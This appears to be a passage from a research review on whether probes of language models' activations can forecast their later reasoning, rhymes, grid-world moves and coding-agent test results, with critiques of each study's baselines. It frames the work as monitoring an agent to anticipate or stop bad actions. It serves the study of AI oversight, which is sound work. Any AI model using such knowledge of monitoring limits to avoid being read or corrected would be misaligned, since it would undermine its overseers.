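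On questions of common sense and general knowledge, the model's earliest activations contained some information about the answer. On almost every task, however, this signal was less accurate than the answer the model gave when made to respond without reasoning. Xu and colleagues conclude that the signal is a rough impression of the answer and not the result of a hidden plan. Asking a copy of the model for an immediate answer would probably give an observer a better early forecast.

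The signal can still help predict whether reasoning is needed. When the first five tokens gave a confident early answer, the researchers stopped the reasoning and had the model answer at once. With a strict threshold, Qwen3-32B skipped the reasoning on 16 percent of the common-sense questions and never on the digit-counting problem, with almost no loss of accuracy across the tasks.

When predicting the text itself, the probe had the actual token among its top five guesses more than half the time for the next two tokens, but its accuracy then fell. It stayed accurate further ahead on problems like digit counting, where the reasoning follows a fixed pattern. Early activations also predicted the length of the reasoning on the counting problem, but an observer could have predicted that from the length of the list. On the loop problem, where the length depends on the path between the two points,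 the prediction was unreliable.

### When the task requires looking ahead

Other problems can't be solved one small step at a time. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, compared two tasks using small models with the architecture of the smallest GPT-3. They were concerned that a probe might add computation of its own, so they compressed the models' activity into a limited set of codes and measured how much information the codes for different moments shared. For two codes X and Y, the mutual information is

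I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ],  summed over all pairs of values x and y

It is 0 if knowing one code says nothing about the other.

In one task, the models continued sentences from an artificial grammar. The activity before the first new token shared the most information with the activity that determined that token, and about a fifth as much with the activity ten tokens later. In the other task, the prompt listed the links of a graph in random order, and the models had to write a path from a start to a goal. Here the early activity still shared a lot of information with the choice of later nodes. On the shorter paths, it shared more with the second node after the start than with the first. This would make sense if the models worked partly backward from the goal, as the Sokoban network does. Training the models to predict several tokens at once made no consistent difference.

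Each graph had two correct paths and a decoy, so the researchers could also check whether a model's activations carried information about the correct path it didn't use. On short paths, the activations of models with ordinary training shared 7.6 times as much information with the unused correct path as with the decoy. On long paths, where these models solved only 60 percent of the problems, the ratio was 1.45. A correct path found in a model's early activations may therefore be one the model won't take.

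These ratios don't measure how often an observer would guess the right path. The codes discard much of the detail in the activity, and Ustaomeroglu and colleagues use the measure only for comparisons within the same experiment. The ratios do show that a single figure for how far ahead language models plan would be misleading, because the same architecture appeared to plan only a short way ahead on one task but not on the other.

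### The rhyme at the end of the next line

Rhyming verse is a convenient test because the end of one line constrains the end of the next. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) gave 14 open models the first line of a couplet, ending in a word such as "fright", and had them write the second. They trained probes to predict the rhyming word from the activations at the line break, on average about eight tokens before that word.

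The probes did far better on couplets than on ordinary text, where predictions eight tokens ahead were no better than ones based on word frequencies. In the largest models, the probes also predicted the rhyme much better from the line break than from the first word of the new line. In Google's Gemma 3 family, this advantage grew from 11 percentage points in the smallest model to 38 in the largest.

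Ma and Rui then tested whether the models used this information. They replaced the activity at the line break with activity from a prompt whose first line ended in a different word, such as "fear", and checked whether the second line rhymed with the new word. When they replaced the activity in every layer, this worked 67 percent of the time in Gemma-3-27B and at most 7 percent of the time in any other model. In most of the others, changing the activity at the last word of the first line worked much better. Those models apparently use the activity at "fright" when they produce the rhyme, even though the line break contains the information too.

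In Gemma-3-27B, the information that controls the rhyme moves from the word to the line break around layer 30. Five attention heads, which copy information between positions, account for most of this transfer. The interventions used only five pairs of prompts, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the difference between Gemma-3-27B and the other models is too large for the small sample to explain.

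An observer could use the probe in any model where it is accurate, whether or not the model uses the information at that position. But anyone who has read "fright" can guess that the next line will end in "night" or "light". The study compares positions inside each model and doesn't include a predictor given only the first line's last word, so we don't know how much the model's activations improve the prediction.

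### How a forecast goes out of date

Early activity may also predict later text poorly because the model's plan changes as it writes. Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, argue that a prompt written by a person leaves a model uncertain about how to continue. As the model adds its own text, which is more like what it tends to produce, it becomes less uncertain and its plan settles. Predictions should therefore be more accurate later in a text.

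In one experiment, two models each wrote 60 random guesses of people's heights in a row, and repeated this from 69 starting numbers. Predictions of the third number ahead, made from the model's activations at each comma, improved over the sequence. The share of variance explained (R²) rose to nearly 0.8 for one model and close to 1 for the other.

The result fits the theory, but repetition is a simpler explanation. The models always chose the most likely next token, which often makes them repeat themselves, and a repeating sequence is easy to predict from the numbers already in it. Comparing predictions from the activations with predictions from those numbers would help decide between the two explanations. Each regression was also scored on the same 69 sequences it was fitted to and could draw on thousands of activation values, so the scores may overstate how well it would predict a new sequence.

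### Five moves in a grid world

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B acted as an agent moving through grids of 7 to 15 cells on each side. It saw the entire grid as text, reasoned, and gave one move at a time. The researchers trained probes to predict its first ten moves all at once from its activations either just before or just after the reasoning.

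Predictions of the next move were correct 66.5 percent of the time when based on activations from after the reasoning, and 41.5 percent when based on activations from before it. For five or more moves in a row, the activations from before the reasoning gave better predictions. The best result for five moves was 7.3 percent, compared with 0.1 percent for random guessing, and the best result for seven was 3.8 percent.

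The model's activity revealed more about distant moves before it reasoned than after. The researchers think this is because reasoning shifts the activity from describing the grid to choosing the next move. In support of this, the accuracy of a separate probe for the contents of each cell fell from 75 percent before the reasoning to 60 percent after it. Unlike the conclusion "go left," which matters for one move, the locations of the agent and the goal matter for the whole route. The model also reasons again before every move, so its activity after one round doesn't need to contain later moves.

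If this is right, the longer forecasts may come from a map rather than a plan, because a probe that can recover the walls and the goal might work out part of the route itself. Larger probes weren't consistently better, which is some evidence against this explanation. But the test set had only 300 trips, so 7.3 percent is about 22 trips, and the point where the two curves cross is uncertain.

Random guessing is also too weak a baseline. The most maze-like grids, where the model performed worst, have only one route to the goal, and the model's moves followed it 66.6 percent of the time. Even there, an observer who calculated the route without reading the model's activations would have matched the probe's average accuracy for the next move. Some five-move stretches must also have been unusually easy. If errors were independent, 41.5 percent accuracy per move would give five correct moves in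 a row only 1.2 percent of the time.

The researchers also calculated the best move on the map they had decoded from the model's activity. Averaged across grid sizes, the model's move was optimal on the decoded map 82.5 percent of the time and on the real grid 86.9 percent of the time, so the real grid was the better guide to the model's moves overall. The decoded map was most useful when the model made a mistake, since about 58 percent of the mistakes were sensible moves on that map. To benefit from this, an observer would have to know in advance when the map and the grid would disagree about the model's move.

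### When beliefs don't determine the action

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, studied the same model in a nine-by-nine grid with a key and a locked door. They decoded a probability for each state the agent might be in and estimated how much it valued each state from the moves it made. For a chosen action a, they define the belief-action gap as

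R = max_b E[g(s_b)] − E[g(s_a)]

Here s_b is the state that action b leads to, g is the estimated value of a state, and E averages over the decoded probabilities. The gap is 0 if the agent takes the best action according to its decoded beliefs and values.

The agent's moves were more consistent with its decoded beliefs after reasoning than before it, with the average gap falling from 0.47 to 0.27 over 3,194 decisions. The decoded beliefs became less precise, as the share of held-out cases in which the probe found the agent's exact cell fell from 35 to 13 percent.

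The size of the gap is uncertain because the estimated values predicted only 29 percent of held-out moves before reasoning and 45 percent after it, compared with 25 percent for guessing. Asking the model about the grid gave more direct evidence. In three examples, it correctly reported that a wall blocked its chosen direction and moved that way anyway. The researchers also tracked 682 changes in the model's preferred move during its reasoning. At least one of its six answers about the current state switched between right and wrong in only 14 of these cases, so monitoring those answers would seldom have explained why its preferred move changed.

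Okcu and colleagues interrupted the model's reasoning at many points and forced it to choose a move, to find which one it preferred at each point. The probability it assigned to the move it eventually made rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter. The preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through. When the text contained an explicit decision, the preference had settled a median of 523 tokens before it.

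This is useful lead time for an observer who wants to stop a bad move, though it covers only one move. Measuring it is also a form of simulation, since it means running the model from a partial text. The observer can't tell at the time that the preference has settled, because the model changed its preference six times on average before settling, and researchers can identify the last change only by reading the rest of the reasoning.

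Interventions suggest that this agent was easier to influence through its written reasoning than through its activations. Adding a sentence that recommended the model's second choice changed its preference every time when the probability of its eventual move was below 0.7, and 62.5 percent of the time when that probability was at least 0.95. Adding a direction associated with a particular move to its activations produced that move in 3.6 percent of cases, the same as adding a random direction. The researchers had chosen a site where probes could read how decided the model was, so activations that are very informative about a model's decision process may still offer little control over it.

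### Knowing the better action and taking the worse one

In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) looked for the value of each possible action in a model's activations. Their two tasks were a five-by-five grid, where the agent saw only neighboring cells but kept a record of what it had seen, and WebShop, a simulated online store. They trained linear probes to identify the better action and compared the probes' choices with the agents'.

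| Model | Grid: probe right, agent wrong | Grid: agent agrees with probe | Shop: probe right, agent wrong | Shop: agent agrees with probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58% | at most 40% | 44% | 48% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 38% | at most 62% | 40% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 34% | at most 66% | 40% | 51% |

The rates of agreement are calculated from the study's figures, with each case in the shop treated as a choice between two products. These are the columns that matter for forecasting. An observer who expected an agent to choose the product with the higher decoded value would have been right about half the time, no better than chance.

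The probes learned to predict which action was better, and did so well, but a forecaster needs a probe that predicts which action the agent will take. An agent's simple habits may also predict its actions better than decoded values do. In the grid, 81 percent of the smallest model's runs included a loop in which it alternated between two actions. An observer who saw such a loop forming could predict that it would continue, even if the agent's activations indicated a better move.

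Luo and colleagues also tried to make the agents use the values. Pushing the activity in the direction read by the probe had small and inconsistent effects. Changes learned from how the activity naturally varied with the values worked better, especially in later layers. Steering the smallest model this way raised its success rate in the grid from 14 to 30 percent. The information can therefore influence the agent's choice, although it often doesn't determine it.

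*A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (Emami, Qiang and Graf, 2026) reports a related mismatch in models trained to solve planning problems such as stacking blocks. Probes could sometimes separate valid from invalid actions even when the probabilities the model gave those actions did not. Models trained on random walks generally had better internal knowledge of the rules than models trained on optimal plans. An observer can use that knowledge to rule out invalid moves, but several valid ones usually remain.

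An observer can decode an agent's beliefs, and even which action would serve it best, without knowing what it will do, so Guthrie's objection to Tolman applies here too. Forecasts that assume the agent will act sensibly on what it represents are likely to fail when it makes mistakes, which may be the actions the observer most wants to predict.

### Test results twenty-five steps ahead

The longest horizon in this group comes from agents that repair software. In *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026) recorded 22,714 runs by two medium-sized open models on 1,231 tasks. At each step, an agent could read files, edit code or run tests. After every edit, the researchers checked whether the program compiled or parsed, whether it passed all the benchmark's tests, whether it failed fewer tests than at the start, and whether it failed any test it had passed at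 the start.

They trained linear probes to predict these results from the models' activity and scored them by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It measures how well a predictor ranks cases:

AUC = P(score⁺ > score⁻) + ½ P(score⁺ = score⁻)

Here score⁺ is the predictor's score for a randomly chosen case in which the program passes, and score⁻ is its score for a randomly chosen case in which the program fails. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. An AUC of 0.83 doesn't mean that 83 percent of the predictions are correct.

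The best probe for whether the current program passes all the tests had an AUC of 0.83. The researchers then trained separate probes to predict the test result up to 50 steps later. The table gives approximate figures for one of the models, Laguna-XS.2, on two sets of tasks.

| Steps ahead | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| 25 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| 50 | 0.52 | 0.60 |

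Silva and colleagues describe this as a programming horizon of about 25 steps. The predictions are above chance, but they are about an outcome. A probe that predicts failing tests doesn't indicate which file the agent will open next or what it will change there. Many sequences of actions lead to the same result, so predicting the result doesn't show that the agent holds any of them internally.

The number of steps also exaggerates how far ahead the probes had to predict. A test result could change only when the program was edited, and a typical run had 52 steps but only two edits. If the two edits fall at random, a stretch of 10 steps contains neither of them 65 percent of the time, and a stretch of 25 steps contains neither 27 percent of the time. In those cases, the probe only had to predict the result for the current program. Even an edit may leave the result unchanged.

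### Could task difficulty explain it?

Some tasks are harder than others, and a model's activations surely reflect what kind of task it is reading. Suppose the agent's program passes on 60 percent of the easier half of tasks and 40 percent of the harder half. A predictor that uses only task difficulty ranks a random pass above a random failure with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and ties them with probability 0.48. Ties count half, so its AUC is 0.36 + 0.24 = 0.60, the level the probes reached 50 steps ahead on SWE-bench Pro. With pass rates of 80 and 20 percent, the AUC would be 0.80.

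The researchers put all runs of the same task in either the training set or the test set, so the probes couldn't just memorize which tasks the agent fails. But a probe could still learn the signs of a hard task, such as a long bug report or an unfamiliar kind of program. Their other control, training on randomly shuffled results, doesn't rule this out. Shuffling removes every real relationship between the activations and the results, including any that comes from difficulty, so the control shows that the probes found a real relationship but not which one.

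The results for whether a program compiles suggest that the probes pick up general features of tasks. On SWE-bench Pro, which includes several programming languages, Laguna's probe reached 0.76 using the model's first layer, which has processed the text very little, and only 0.78 using the best layer. On SWE-bench Verified, where the tasks are in Python and nearly all the programs parse, the first layer was at chance and the best layer reached 0.57. The signal nearly disappeared when the researchers applied probes from one set of tasks to the other. Recognizing the programming language might account for much of the signal on SWE-bench Pro.

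A task's difficulty doesn't change during a run, so if the probes for passing all tests had detected only difficulty, their accuracy should have been roughly the same at every horizon. It fell steeply instead, so part of the signal must concern the program's current condition. Some of that information could come from the text, since agents run tests as they work and see the output. Difficulty is the most plausible explanation for the plateau after 25 steps.

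The researchers could settle much of this with the existing recordings, which include up to ten runs of each task. They could compare runs that eventually passed with failed runs of the same task, which would hold difficulty constant. They could also test the probes only where an upcoming edit changes the result, and compare them with a predictor that sees the task description and the latest test output. If the probes still predicted better, the activations would contain information specific to the coming edits. Even then, showing that the agent uses this information would require an intervention, which the study leaves to future work.

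### Compared with a whole run

Twenty-five steps is about half of a typical run in that study, but at that distance the probes predicted only one of four outcomes better than guessing, and only slightly or moderately so. The probes in the grid world predicted ten moves, but even the first five were seldom all correct. For comparison, the runs Okcu and colleagues analyzed averaged 16 moves. Predictions within single texts reach even less far ahead. A typical coding run contained about 36,000 tokens, so a prediction of the next eight tokens covers about 1/4,500 of the run.

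The coding agents had a limit of 100 steps, and current agents often work for much longer. The models in all these studies were also open ones of modest size. Because errors compound, these results don't suggest that an observer could read out the individual actions of a long run from activations at its start. Researchers have come closer to predicting how a run will end, or predicting an agent's next decision shortly before the agent makes it.

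None of these studies tested for temporal proximity, meaning whether states that tend to follow one another have similar representations, or compared the activations with a successor representation. They tested whether a probe could decode an answer, a word, a move or an outcome from the activations, or measured how much information two moments shared. The map decoded from GPT-OSS-20B is spatial, showing what is in each cell of the grid. Language models can form maps of a graph while reading a prompt, but these results don't connect such maps to an agent's later actions. The coding runs would be a good place to look for a connection, because they include both the models' activations and the test results after every edit.
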